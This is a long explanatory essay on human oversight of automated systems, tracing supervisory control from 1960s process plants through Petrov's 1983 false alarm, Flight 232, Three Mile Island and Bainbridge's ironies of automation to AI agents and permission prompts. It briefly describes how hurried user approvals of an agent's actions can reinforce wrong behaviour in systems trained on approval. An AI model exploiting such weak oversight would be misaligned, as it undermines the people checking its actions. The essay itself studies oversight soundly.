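# Meaningful human oversight of automated systems: its origins in safety engineering and human factors, and its extension to AI

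## What it means to oversee an automated system

Human oversight of an automated system means assigning people to monitor a machine that does most of a task, and to intervene when it errs or creates a risk. Power stations, airliners and chemical plants have relied on this for decades, and the European Union has written it into its law on artificial intelligence (AI). Much of the vocabulary comes from engineering, especially the control rooms where computers began to take over routine adjustments around 1960.

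An early example is a distillation column, a tower that separates a mixture by boiling, at Monsanto's ethylene plant in Texas City, Texas. *Direct digital control at the threshold* (Kloch and Schoeffler, 1964) describes an experiment in which Monsanto and the computer maker Bunker-Ramo used a computer to control ten of the column's temperatures, pressures and flows. The computer sampled each one once a second and calculated a new setting for the device that controlled it. All ten responded at least as well as they had under the older analog controllers, and most responded faster and more smoothly. An operator watching the column would have had little left to adjust.

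Each of the ten was a control loop, a cycle of measuring and correcting that holds some quantity near a target. A sensor reads the temperature, say. The controller subtracts the reading from the target, which engineers call the set-point, and the difference is the error: with a set-point of 100 degrees and a reading of 97, the error is 3. From the error the controller works out how far to move a steam valve. The valve moves, the temperature changes, and the next reading starts the cycle again. A simple digital controller needs only two errors for each correction:

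change in valve setting = A × present error + B × previous error

The constants A and B depend on how strongly engineers want the loop to respond and on the time between readings. Because the sum has the same form for every loop, one computer can serve a whole plant. Kloch and Schoeffler estimated that 200 loops would need about 150 readings a second, too fast for a person to approve each correction.

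*History and future of human-automation interaction* (Janssen, Donker and colleagues, 2019) adopts the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* definition of automation as the application of machines to tasks that people once did or that would otherwise be impossible. At Texas City, the automated task was making corrections. In Kloch and Schoeffler's general design, the operator keeps a manual station for requesting printouts, entering new set-points or overriding the computer. Before each correction, the computer checks whether the reading is within preset limits. If it isn't, an alarm sounds and control returns to the operator, who therefore takes over the loop just when it has stopped behaving normally. This is a fail-safe role, in which the designers expect a person to bring the process to a safe state when the automation cannot.

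Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a workshop for the US National Research Council, gives the term a strict and a broad sense. In the strict sense, people set the starting conditions, make occasional adjustments and receive information, while a computer closes the control loop through its own sensors and actuators. The broad sense also includes a computer that processes data for display, or turns an operator's command into detailed actions, without responding to the results by itself. The name comes from an analogy with a manager supervising staff. The supervisor plans, instructs the computer, monitors it, intervenes when necessary and learns from what happened.

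Their simplest example is an elevator operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the "door open" button to reverse the automatic closing. Later, *Why human factors science is demonstrably necessary* (de Winter and Hancock, 2021) listed elevators and dishwashers among the few systems that run fully automatically, with no person in the control loop once someone has set the goal.

Supervisory control systems vary in how much the computer may do before a person acts. Kloch and Schoeffler noted that a second computer could calculate the best set-points for a plant and send them to the controllers "either automatically or through an operator". The operator is in the loop if the system must wait for them to act, and on the loop if the system acts unless someone stops it. Both arrangements existed by 1959. *Process Computer Control Concepts* (1959) describes an arrangement in which the computer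 reported yields, heat balances and other guides, and the operator used them to reset the controls by hand. That same year, an RW-300 computer at a Texaco refinery closed the loop on a chemical process by itself, according to the Computer History Museum's *Texaco refinery, Port Arthur, Texas*. An engineer who later installed IBM computers in paper mills recalled, in *We’ve Heard of ROLMs; But What the Heck is a Dual-ROLM?* (2011), being "a bit spooked" by control knobs that turned with nobody touching them.

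In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) observed that once a computer runs a process plant, two tasks remain for the person: monitoring the automation and taking over from it. These require different skills. Monitoring takes attention and a knowledge of what correct behaviour looks like. This can be hard in a batch process, where the right temperature changes through the run and a reading that was fine an hour ago may now indicate a fault. Taking over means steadying the process by hand, which requires a feel for how far and when to move a control, and finding the fault, which requires an understanding of the plant and its recent behaviour. A trainee might therefore watch the gauges competently and call for help at the right moment, yet be unable to steady the process with the valves.

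People sometimes share the job of taking over with automatic systems. Sheridan and Hennessy described nuclear plants in which an extreme abnormality electronically triggers the main safeguards, such as high-pressure coolant injection. The operators then take the follow-up actions, and they manage less threatening failures entirely themselves.

### Oversight and control

Everyday speech and many regulations use "oversight" and "control" almost interchangeably. Manheim and Homewood argue in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) that this vagueness lets organisations claim a safeguard without saying what it does. They use "control" for operational measures, applied before or while a system runs, that are meant to prevent failures. They use "oversight" for work done mostly afterwards, or at the level of policy and management, to detect failures, repair them or give someone a reason to avoid the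 next one.

Fuel injection in a car is an example of control. The pump works too fast for anyone to supervise it, so engineers define its limits in advance and build them into the mechanism. An appeal is an example of oversight, in which a person harmed by an automated judgment asks a human reviewer to reconsider it. Control depends on someone having specified the limits correctly for every situation that matters. An appeal can deal with a case nobody foresaw, but only if the reviewer can recognise the error and the harm can still be undone. A bank can reverse a fraudulent payment it discovers the next day, but the harm from many accidents is irreversible.

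Oversight and control can overlap. Manheim and Homewood also describe "active oversight", in which a person watches a system in real time and triggers a control when something goes wrong. This preventive oversight needs control to work. In their example, a human quality inspector on a factory line oversees the line and removes its mistakes after the fact if the two are treated as separate systems, but is part of the control if they are treated as one system. They leave this choice to management, but ask whoever makes it to write down what the inspector is there to prevent and how.

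Most writing on AI uses "human oversight" more broadly than this, to mean both watching and stepping in. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers, gives the fullest recent definition. In its working definition, human oversight of an AI system is a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using the system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law call for it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm.

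The word "deliberate" in this definition excludes a colleague who happens to notice a mistake, so an organisation has to give someone the job of oversight and train them for it. Under this definition, oversight must also reduce harm, so a person who is present, attentive and properly appointed may still not provide effective oversight. Gaube and colleagues add that to intervene, a person must understand when to act and have the power to change the outcome. Their test of reduced harm is hard to apply, since the overseer of a system that seldom fails may go years without a harm to prevent.

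There are several standards for human oversight of an automated system. In a handover, the person takes the task back when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence, as an operator must when an alarm sounds at a chemical plant. In error detection, the person notices that a particular output is wrong and decides whether to override it, as a radiologist might with an AI reading of a head scan. The most demanding standard is synergy, where the person and system together do better than either would alone, so the person must also avoid overriding correct outputs.

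### From radar watches to AI agents

Systematic study of people who tend machines began in the Second World War. Radar and sonar created a new kind of job, in which operators sat at a set for hours in case a faint signal appeared. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out how long operators could keep watch before they started missing signals. De Winter and Hancock date the discipline of human factors, the study of how people and machines work together, to these years. Sheridan (2020), an MIT engineer who helped found the study of supervisory control, recalls in his history *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* that people sometimes called the early work "knobs and dials engineering". Designers had built displays that operators could not read and controls that smaller operators could not reach.

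After the war, researchers began to ask how to divide work between people and machines, as well as how to shape the controls. The American psychologist Paul Fitts edited a 1951 report on air traffic control that compared what people and machines do well. In the popular version of that comparison, as Janssen and colleagues summarise it, people are better at judgment and machines are better at repetitive, routine tasks.

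Supervisory control began with the computer. De Winter and Hancock trace its formal description to work on remote space operations by William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan in 1967. An operator on Earth cannot steer a distant vehicle by watching it respond, because the signal takes too long (about 20 minutes for the round trip to Mars). The operator instead sends a goal and leaves the steering to a computer on site. This arrangement became common in cockpits and process plants during the 1970s. Human supervision became a more urgent concern after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, when, Sheridan remarks, the nuclear industry "suddenly" discovered human factors. Even so, Sheridan and Hennessy described designers in 1984 as "neophytes" at building systems for a person to supervise.

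Diplomats took up human oversight because of autonomous weapons. In November 2012, Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, a report against "killer robots". In 2013, the British organisation Article 36 began to press for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks, and the countries that belong to the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to discuss autonomous weapons.

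AI regulation followed, starting in 2019, when the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted principles for AI. That year, an expert group advising the European Commission also listed human agency and oversight first among its requirements for trustworthy AI. The EU's AI Act of 2024 made human oversight a legal duty. According to Gaube and colleagues, its Article 14 requires people to oversee high-risk systems to reduce the risks that remain after technical safeguards.

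In 2025 and 2026, ordinary users took on the job of oversight. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out many steps with tools, such as running commands or editing files. It may stop to show a permission prompt, which asks the user to approve its next action. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this makes one person both the user and the overseer. Unlike the control-room operator, whose job was to run the plant, the user of an agent usually has other work to finish.

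### Three lineages of "human in the loop"

The phrase is troublesome partly because it has several histories. Mitchell and colleagues identify three and argue that they have converged in the AI agent.

The person overseeing an automated system has a different role in each of three traditions. In the tradition labelled aviation, the person is there to prevent unintended harm. The label is loose, since Bainbridge's paper, which is grouped with this tradition, deals mainly with chemical and similar plants. In the autonomous-weapons tradition, the person authorises actions with serious consequences. In machine learning, the person labels examples or judges a model's outputs, and engineers use the answers to train the model further.

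Mistakes matter differently in each of these jobs. Someone who labels thousands of training examples can mislabel a fair number without ruining the model, as long as the errors are not all biased in the same direction. A safety monitor can be right for months and still fail by missing one critical event. When someone authorises an action, it also matters whether they understood it and were free to refuse, because others will hold them answerable for it.

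A single permission prompt can serve as a safety check, an authorisation and a source of evidence about the system's behaviour. Suppose a coding agent asks to run a command that deletes a folder. The user is supposed to notice if the folder contains the only copy of something, and clicking "approve" authorises the deletion. The developer may later treat the click as evidence that the agent behaved well. A hurried approval then fails as a safety check and may also reinforce the wrong behaviour in the next version of the system. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a risk for systems whose training rewards approval.

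### Where the disagreement lies

Defenders of human oversight argue that a person should remain as the last safeguard, because designers cannot foresee every failure and people can improvise. Human-factors researchers object that people are bad at monitoring reliable machines, and that automation makes them worse at taking over. Some designers accept much of that evidence but blame the way the machines are designed, and would build automation that its supervisor can follow and direct. Advocates of meaningful human control want a system's actions to reflect human reasons and someone to be answerable for them, and argue that having a person at a screen does not guarantee either. Others would replace much human approval with automatic checks and keep people for the decisions that need them. Lawmakers have meanwhile made oversight a legal duty, which critics say fails when it requires people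 to do something they cannot do.

Much of the disagreement about overseeing automated systems is about whether people can keep watch over a machine that rarely fails. Views also differ on whether the task changes when the overseer cannot tell from the system why it acted, as often happens with AI, and on who is responsible when the overseer could not have prevented the harm.

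## The case for the person as the last safeguard

Designers can automate responses only to faults they have anticipated. Defenders of human oversight want a person present to deal with unanticipated faults and to question readings that look wrong.

### The Fitts list

Ten American psychologists made an early version of this argument while advising the board planning the country's air traffic control. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951) considered arrangements ranging from fully automatic control to control by people with better displays. To help the board choose, they drew up the comparison of people and machines that engineers now call the Fitts list.

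| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly and then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for long periods and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
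| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

Improvisation and judgment matter most in an emergency. Fitts and colleagues observed that a machine is limited to the kinds of solution its designer planned for, whereas a person may think of others. An experienced controller facing a new kind of emergency can draw on similar ones, including some they have only heard about. The psychologists called this flexibility "insurance against complete breakdown in emergencies".

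The psychologists had little evidence for this claim. Their main example was the automatic telephone exchange, which had sometimes failed completely when a disaster overloaded it. Informed observers believed human switchboard operators would have put at least some calls through. The psychologists doubted that the same was true of machines in general, and suggested checking it against records from wartime and floods.

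To divide tasks with the list, an engineer breaks a system down into functions and judges whether a person or a machine would perform each one better. In air traffic control, a computer would calculate arrival times, and a controller would decide what to do about a suddenly blocked runway. De Winter and Dodou (2011) explain in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* that engineers following the list literally should automate everything the machine does better and leave the rest to the operator. They cite a 1997 review in which the list and its variants were still the most widely used technique for dividing tasks.

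De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a broad theory of why people automate some tasks and keep others. Its critics argue that people and computers do not have fixed strengths, because giving a task to a computer changes what the person knows and can do. Bainbridge objected that the list leaves out how operators are to keep up their skills. Machines have also gained several abilities that Fitts and his colleagues listed in 1951 as human strengths, including pattern recognition, though they had warned that they could not foresee what engineers would build.

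The list supports human monitoring less than its reputation suggests. Fitts and colleagues valued people's ability to improvise, but urged "great caution" in assuming that a person could watch a complex automatic machine and take over when it failed. They proposed instead that machines monitor people, for example by stopping a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. The case for a person as the last safeguard therefore depends heavily on what people have done when a design failed.

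### The false alarm of September 1983

The best-known example comes from Serpukhov-15, a bunker south of Moscow where Soviet officers monitored satellites designed to detect American missile launches. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command there just after midnight on 26 September 1983. Relations with the United States were very tense, and Soviet pilots had shot down a Korean airliner weeks before. Petrov's job was to judge whether a satellite warning was genuine and report to his superiors.

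An alarm sounded and a panel flashed the word "Start". According to The Washington Post's *I Had A Funny Feeling In My Gut* (1999), which draws on an interview with Petrov, the system first indicated one missile launch from a US base, then more, up to five intercontinental missiles. The signals came so quickly that an alert went to the general staff automatically, before Petrov could assess it. Petrov later told the BBC that the computer had rated the alert's reliability as "highest".

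With a phone in one hand and an intercom in the other, Petrov decided in less than five minutes that the alarm was false, and reported it as a malfunction. There were several reasons to doubt it:

- Petrov's superiors had often said that an American attack would be massive, meant to overwhelm the Soviet defences at one stroke. "When people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles," Petrov recalled thinking.
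- Petrov had worked on the satellite system since its beginnings in the 1970s. The authorities had rushed it into service, and Petrov considered it "raw".
- Ground radars showed no missiles. This was weak evidence so early on, because radar cannot see over the horizon and would have picked up real missiles only some minutes after the satellites did.
- The alert had passed 28 or 29 levels of checks, and Petrov found it suspicious that a signal could get through them all so clearly.

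None of this proved that the alarm was false. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), Petrov put the odds at 50-50 and recalled feeling sure only 23 minutes later, when no missiles had landed. His instructions were to rely on the computer's readings, and he believed that the other officers on the team, all professional soldiers, would have reported the alarm as real.

Sunlight reflecting off clouds probably caused the false alarm. The designers had positioned the satellites to view the American missile fields at a grazing angle, through a lot of atmosphere, which should have dimmed any such reflections. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, worked out that the sun, the satellite and a missile base in Montana were in line that night. Near the autumn equinox, high clouds above the base could have reflected a bright flash into the satellite's infrared sensors, so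 the angle chosen to prevent false alarms probably helped to cause this one. Engineers rewrote the software, and the next year the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite to view the missile fields from a different angle.

Petrov corrected a false reading under great pressure, but he was probably not the last barrier to nuclear war. At least three levels of command stood between the bunker and any decision to launch. Soviet forces also planned to retaliate after nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, so a satellite alarm alone would not have triggered a launch. Nobody knows what the higher commanders would have done if Petrov had confirmed the attack, so the common claim in popular accounts that he prevented a nuclear war goes further than the evidence.

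Petrov's main reason for doubt also depended on luck. Forden points out in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that the sunlight could have produced hundreds of apparent launches, which is what Petrov's superiors had taught officers to expect in a real attack. In the United States in November 1979, early-warning screens showed a massive Soviet strike after someone mistakenly loaded a realistic training tape into the computer. Officers there could not dismiss the attack as implausibly small. They checked the raw satellite data and contacted the radar stations, found no missiles in either, and cancelled the alert within minutes. They did the same in June 1980, when a faulty chip made the displays show two missiles, then none, then 200.

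### A failure without a procedure

The classic case of improvisation in aviation is United Airlines Flight 232. On 19 July 1989, the tail engine of this DC-10 airliner broke apart in flight. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *United Airlines Flight 232 McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10*, the debris led to the loss of all three hydraulic systems that powered the flight controls. The pilots could no longer move the surfaces on the wings and tail that steer the aircraft. They radioed the airline's maintenance staff, who had no procedure to offer.

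The aircraft was rolling to the right, and the crew feared it would turn over. They cut the left engine to idle and put the right engine on full power, and the wings slowly levelled. From then on they steered with the two remaining engines, using more thrust on one side to turn and changing the total thrust to climb or descend. An off-duty instructor travelling as a passenger came forward to work the throttles. They reached the airport at Sioux City, Iowa, where the aircraft crashed as they tried to land. Of the 296 people aboard, 111 suffered fatal injuries.

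Without the crew's improvisation, probably no one would have survived, although the aircraft was lost. Investigators later had DC-10 pilots attempt the same landing in a simulator and concluded that reaching a chosen point on the runway at a chosen speed was largely a matter of chance.

The designers had given the aircraft three hydraulic systems so that it could keep flying if one or two failed. A safety expert in the Los Angeles Times' *Fear of Flying* said that engineers expected all three to fail about once in 300 years. Such estimates are sound only if the systems fail for separate reasons, and here one engine destroyed all three.

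Crews also save aircraft by following procedures. In 2010, an engine on a Qantas A380 burst shortly after take-off from Singapore and damaged many of the aircraft's systems. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight uncontained engine failure Airbus A380-842, VH-OQA, overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013), the crew worked through the required actions for each failure and landed safely. Designers had foreseen the individual failures, though perhaps not so many at once. Flight 232 is better evidence for the person as the last safeguard because its crew had to invent the procedure.

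### How safety engineers count a person

Rescues like these show that a person can succeed as a safeguard, but not how often. Engineers need to estimate this when they decide whether a plant is safe enough, and they usually do so by treating the person as one of several protection layers, which are safeguards that should each stop an accident even if the others have failed. A chemical reactor might have an ordinary control system, an alarm that calls an operator, an automatic shutdown and a relief valve that releases excess pressure. The operator is seldom the last layer here, because the shutdown and the valve come afterwards.

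For each layer, engineers estimate a probability of failure on demand, the chance that it will not work when needed. The standard handbook on the method is *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001), from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body. It gives an operator's response to an alarm a value of 0.1, meaning that the operator is expected to stop nine accidents in ten, provided that the signal is clear, the action is simple and well documented, and there is enough time.

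Suppose that the reactor's control system fails once in ten years in a way that raises the pressure, and that only the operator and the relief valve stand in the way of an explosion. With the handbook's value of 0.01 for the valve, the expected frequency of explosions is:

0.1 per year × 0.1 (operator fails) × 0.01 (valve fails) = 0.0001 per year

That is one explosion in 10,000 years, compared with one in 1,000 without the operator. IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in the process industries, also limits the risk reduction a plant can claim for any layer that relies on the ordinary control system to a factor of ten. That limit applies to operators' response to an ordinary alarm, however skilled they are.

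The value for an operator depends above all on time. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann estimated its effect in their *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* (1983), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Their basic curve gives the probability that a control-room team will fail to diagnose an abnormal event within a certain time. The probability is 1 at one minute, 0.1 at 10 minutes, 0.01 at 20 minutes, 0.001 at 30 minutes and 0.0001 at an hour. These are expert judgments, not measured failure rates, and Swain and Guttmann allowed for an error of a factor of ten in either direction at 30 minutes. The estimates also cover only diagnosis, and exclude mistakes the team might make when acting on a correct diagnosis.

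Germany's standard for reactor protection systems, KTA 3501, requires automatic systems to cope with an accident for the first 30 minutes without any manual action. Operators may still act during that time if they see something useful to do, but designers cannot rely on those actions when showing that the plant is safe.

By these standards, Petrov's judgment would have earned almost no credit in advance. He decided in less than five minutes, when Swain and Guttmann would expect most reactor teams to still be working out what had happened. Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* (2021) says that Petrov understood the limits of machine analysis, and argues that systems that decide in milliseconds leave no room for such a person. It also says he had 30 minutes, but that is closer to the total warning that the satellites were meant to give Soviet leaders, so the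 example is even less typical than the article suggests.

### Why independence decides the value

Multiplying the probabilities in the reactor example is correct only if the layers fail independently. If the control system fails because of a faulty sensor that also feeds the alarm, the alarm does not sound and the operator does not respond. The handbook on protection layers therefore gives no credit to a safeguard that the original fault can disable.

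A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Imagine 1,000 dangerous faults and an alarm that misses 1% of them. Assume that the plant survives every fault the alarm detects. That leaves 10 faults for the operator, who catches 90% of what the alarm misses when checking the plant independently:

1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 1 fault gets through

Now suppose that the operator looks at the plant only when the alarm sounds. The alarm is silent for all 10 of the missed faults, so the operator's chance of overlooking them is 1:

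1,000 × 0.01 × 1 = 10 faults get through

The second operator may be as skilled as the first, and might correctly identify all 990 faults that set off the alarm. That record would look excellent in an audit, but the plant would be no safer against faults the alarm misses than if it had no operator. The relevant measure is the share of those missed faults that the operator catches, and a plant can determine it only by finding or simulating such faults.

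Most real operators fall somewhere between the two. Swain and Guttmann devised formulas for cases where failure at one human task makes failure at the next more likely. If N is the chance of failure at the second task on its own, the chance after a first failure rises to (1 + 19N)/20 for low dependence, (1 + 6N)/7 for moderate dependence and (1 + N)/2 for high dependence. Applying these formulas to an alarm and an operator, with N = 0.1, gives a rough estimate for the cases in between.

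| How far the operator depends on the alarm | Operator's chance of missing a fault the alarm missed | Faults that get through, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.10 | 1 |
| Low | 0.145 | 1.5 |
| Moderate | 0.23 | 2.3 |
| High | 0.55 | 5.5 |
| Completely | 1 | 10 |

Even moderate dependence more than doubles the number of faults that get through. Training the operator does little to prevent this if the dependence comes from a shared source of information. For example, a tank may have a float that measures the liquid level and triggers an alarm when the tank is nearly full. If the float sticks, an operator who reads the level from the same float will see a normal value, however carefully they look. A second operator at the same display would add little. An operator who compares how much liquid has flowed in and out could work out that the tank is nearly full.

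The same reasoning applies to false alarms, which were the danger in 1979 and 1983. An officer who accepts every warning gives no protection against a false one. The American officers had satellite and radar data that did not pass through the faulty computer display. Petrov had radar data too, but relied mainly on his beliefs about how a war would start and on his experience with an unfinished system. Those beliefs came from outside the satellite system, so its error did not affect them, though they could have been wrong for other reasons.

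Independent information also has to reach someone who is free to use it. Petrov could contradict the computer and report a malfunction, even though the instructions favoured the computer's reading. A rule requiring him to pass on every alert with a high reliability rating would have removed the safeguard, even if he knew just as much.

### Variability as an asset

Such calculations treat a person as a component with a failure rate. The safety researchers Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, argue that this leaves out most of what people contribute. Engineers have generally seen the variability of human work as a defect and tried to reduce it through training, procedures, better design and automation. Hollnagel and Dekker call this variability "an indispensable asset", because few of those measures would work without people who adjust what they do.

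The argument starts from the difference between work as its planners imagine it and work as people do it. Planners cannot know every condition in which someone will use a machine or follow a procedure, so there is always a gap, and workers fill it by adapting. Tighter rules can make matters worse if they take away the freedom to adapt without closing the gap.

In one of their examples, a hospital introduced a new computer system to monitor patients during heart surgery. Its default display did not let the anaesthetic team follow rapid changes in blood pressure. Before every operation, technicians therefore went through a long series of steps to connect the sensors, label the channels and bring up a more useful screen, which the staff came to call the "normal" one. Anyone looking at the results would have seen a monitoring system that worked, and might not have noticed how much it depended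 on the technicians.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when a design prevents people from adapting. The aircraft had software that could push its nose down, but Boeing did not tell pilots it existed and insisted that pilots of earlier 737s needed no extra training. Two of the aircraft crashed. Hollnagel and Dekker argue that Boeing had denied the pilots the chance to develop the skills they would need when the software acted unexpectedly. The crew of Flight 232 had not been trained for their emergency either, but they could see which controls had failed, and the throttles still worked.

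This is a stronger defence of human involvement than the claim that a person might prevent a disaster once in a career. If workers make small corrections all the time, accident statistics will miss most of the value of those corrections, because a fault that someone corrects early never becomes an accident. This also makes the argument hard to test. Hollnagel and Dekker do not estimate how many accidents variability prevents or causes, and a technician who improvises a connection can get it wrong. Their best examples involve people actively doing the work, such as the technicians who rebuilt their display before each operation. A person whose only job is to watch has far fewer chances to adapt and learns less about where the design falls short.

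## The human-factors objection: monitoring is a task people do badly

Human-factors researchers accept that people can improvise, but they argue that a job made up mostly of watching leaves people badly prepared to do so when they must. They developed this argument around 1980, soon after the accident at Three Mile Island, the most serious in the history of American commercial nuclear power.

### Three Mile Island

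At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the second reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, lost the normal supply of water to its steam generators. The water was no longer carrying heat away from the reactor, so the pressure inside rose until a relief valve opened. The reactor shut down automatically eight seconds later, according to Marsh's *Nuclear Reactor Partial Meltdown* (2023). So far the equipment had worked as designed. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

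A light on the control panel seemed to show that the valve had closed, but according to BTW Media's account of the instruments, it showed only that an electrical command to close had been sent. Other signs pointed to a leak. The drain pipe was hotter than normal, a sump was filling, radiation was rising inside the containment building, and the reactor's pressure was falling. But more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators could not suppress the unimportant ones. No instrument showed directly that the cooling water was turning to steam.

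The operators also believed that too much water was entering the reactor. *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the American industry's trade body, explains that the instruments indicated this too, so the operators did not replace the escaping water. They cut back the emergency cooling, and the fuel overheated. The reactor suffered severe damage, although most of the radiation stayed inside the plant.

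This case is a problem for anyone who counts the operator as a protection layer. Giving that layer a failure probability of 0.1 allows for operators who sometimes do nothing, but not for operators who make matters worse, as these did. Roger Mattson, a senior official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, told the inquiry that regulators had assumed "the operator was a force for good". On that assumption, leaving the operator out of a safety analysis could only make the analysis more cautious.

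The President's Commission that investigated the accident agreed that the operators' mistakes had turned a minor incident into a serious one. It also found that deficient training had left them unprepared, and that equipment failures had helped hide the plant's real condition. Engineers had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, which happens so fast that machines must respond by themselves. They had studied small leaks much less, though these develop slowly and require people to make decisions.

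In September 1977, an event at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant began almost exactly as the Three Mile Island accident later did, with a relief valve that stayed open. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse, defends the Three Mile Island operators in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. After the Davis-Besse event, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied the reactor systems, warned that operators had wrongly turned off emergency cooling and urged the company to send out clear instructions. The company still had not done so when the accident happened thirteen months after the warning.

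### Automation in the cockpit

Cheap microprocessors were meanwhile making it possible to automate much of what an airline crew did. In *Flight-Deck Automation*, a report for the US space agency NASA, Wiener and Curry (1980) argued that the question was no longer whether engineers could automate a task but whether they should. They thought cockpits might already be more automated than was best.

Neither author opposed automation as such. They credited the ground proximity warning system, an alarm that sounds when an aircraft is dangerously close to terrain, with a sharp fall in such crashes after 1974. They also cited an analysis in which a 3% fuel saving would raise a large airline's profits by 23%. But they doubted that automation would eliminate human error, and they described accidents in which it had created new opportunities for error.

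In December 1972, the crew of an Eastern Airlines jet near Miami left the autopilot flying at 2,000 feet while they investigated a landing-gear light that had not come on. The autopilot disengaged and the aircraft began a slow descending spiral. An altitude alert chimed, but nobody noticed the descent, and the aircraft hit the ground. Wiener and Curry remarked that autopilots have "a disconcerting way of failing 'gracefully'", so a crew may not notice the failure until the aircraft is far from where it should be.

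Another accident involved a device meant to prevent crews from shutting down the wrong engine when one fails on take-off. The device, fitted to some propeller aircraft, detected a loss of power in an engine and turned its propeller blades edge-on to the air to reduce drag. In March 1979, a broken hose triggered the device on a healthy engine as a small airliner left Los Angeles. The crew then shut down the other, working engine, and the aircraft came down in the Pacific.

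Wiener and Curry distinguished automation of control, where a person monitors the computer, from automation of monitoring, where the computer monitors the person. Engineers can introduce either without the other. For example, a pilot flying by hand with a ground proximity alarm has manual control and automated monitoring, which is close to what Fitts and his colleagues recommended in 1951. Pilots face fatigue and a high workload when there is little automation of either kind, and risk boredom, complacency and a loss of competence when there is a lot of both.

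The evidence for that loss was thin. Wiener and Curry knew of no accident in which investigators had cited it, and relied on reports from pilot trainers. One training manager wrote that good first officers showed "inactivity or complacency" when they returned to an older jet after eight or nine months on a highly automated one. The airline doubled their training time on its routes. Some pilots regularly switched off the autopilot to stay in practice. Researchers now use the term "automation complacency" to mean checking a system less because it has worked reliably so far.

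### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, drew many of these concerns together in 1983. She defined an irony as a combination of circumstances whose result is the direct opposite of what one might expect. Automation is ironic in this sense because engineers automate when they think operators are unreliable, yet the operator's contribution may become more crucial as the control system becomes more advanced.

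The problem starts when designers automate whatever they can specify and leave the operator "an arbitrary collection of tasks". Designers don't choose these tasks because they suit a person or fit together, and often give little thought to helping the operator do them. The operator may also have to deal with the designers' mistakes.

Manual skill also fades without use. To raise a process from 100 to 110 degrees, experienced operators make a few well-judged adjustments and the temperature climbs smoothly. Inexperienced operators open the steam valve too far, see the temperature overshoot, then close the valve too far, so the temperature swings around the target. An experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may have become a beginner again. If their first correction goes badly, they can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or they misjudged the adjustment. And because something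 is probably wrong when they take over, they need more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

Knowledge of the process also becomes harder to recall when it is seldom used. Bainbridge argued that operators acquire this knowledge by trying things and seeing what happens, and that they understand and remember little of what they learn only in a classroom. Former manual operators were running many of the automated plants of her day, but their successors would not have the same experience.

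Even an expert needs time to catch up with what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. They build up predictions and plans more than a list of readings. For example, they may work out that a tank will be full by ten, so the drain must open before then. Researchers later used the term "situation awareness" for a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. An operator who has to act at once must act without most of it, and so responds slowly or poorly. This is now known as the out-of-the-loop problem.

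Limiting the operator's job to watching and calling for help does not avoid these problems. Bainbridge cited Mackworth's vigilance experiments as showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. An alarm therefore has to do the watching, and then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

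Bainbridge's last objection to monitoring is that checking a computer's decisions is "an impossible task". If engineers can fully specify a decision, a computer can make it faster than a person and take more factors into account. The person therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because human judgment was inadequate, it is unclear why that judgment should decide which results to accept.

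Monitoring is also unpleasant work. Bainbridge called it "very boring but very responsible", with no chance to gain the skills that the responsibility requires. She knew of a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual.

She called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training. A plant with several alarms a day gives its operators regular practice at thinking about the process and controlling it. If engineers improve the plant until operators have to intervene only once every few years, the operators lose that practice and the company has to provide it some other way. Teaching them to follow written procedures isn't enough, because procedures can't cover every case.

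### What Bainbridge proposed

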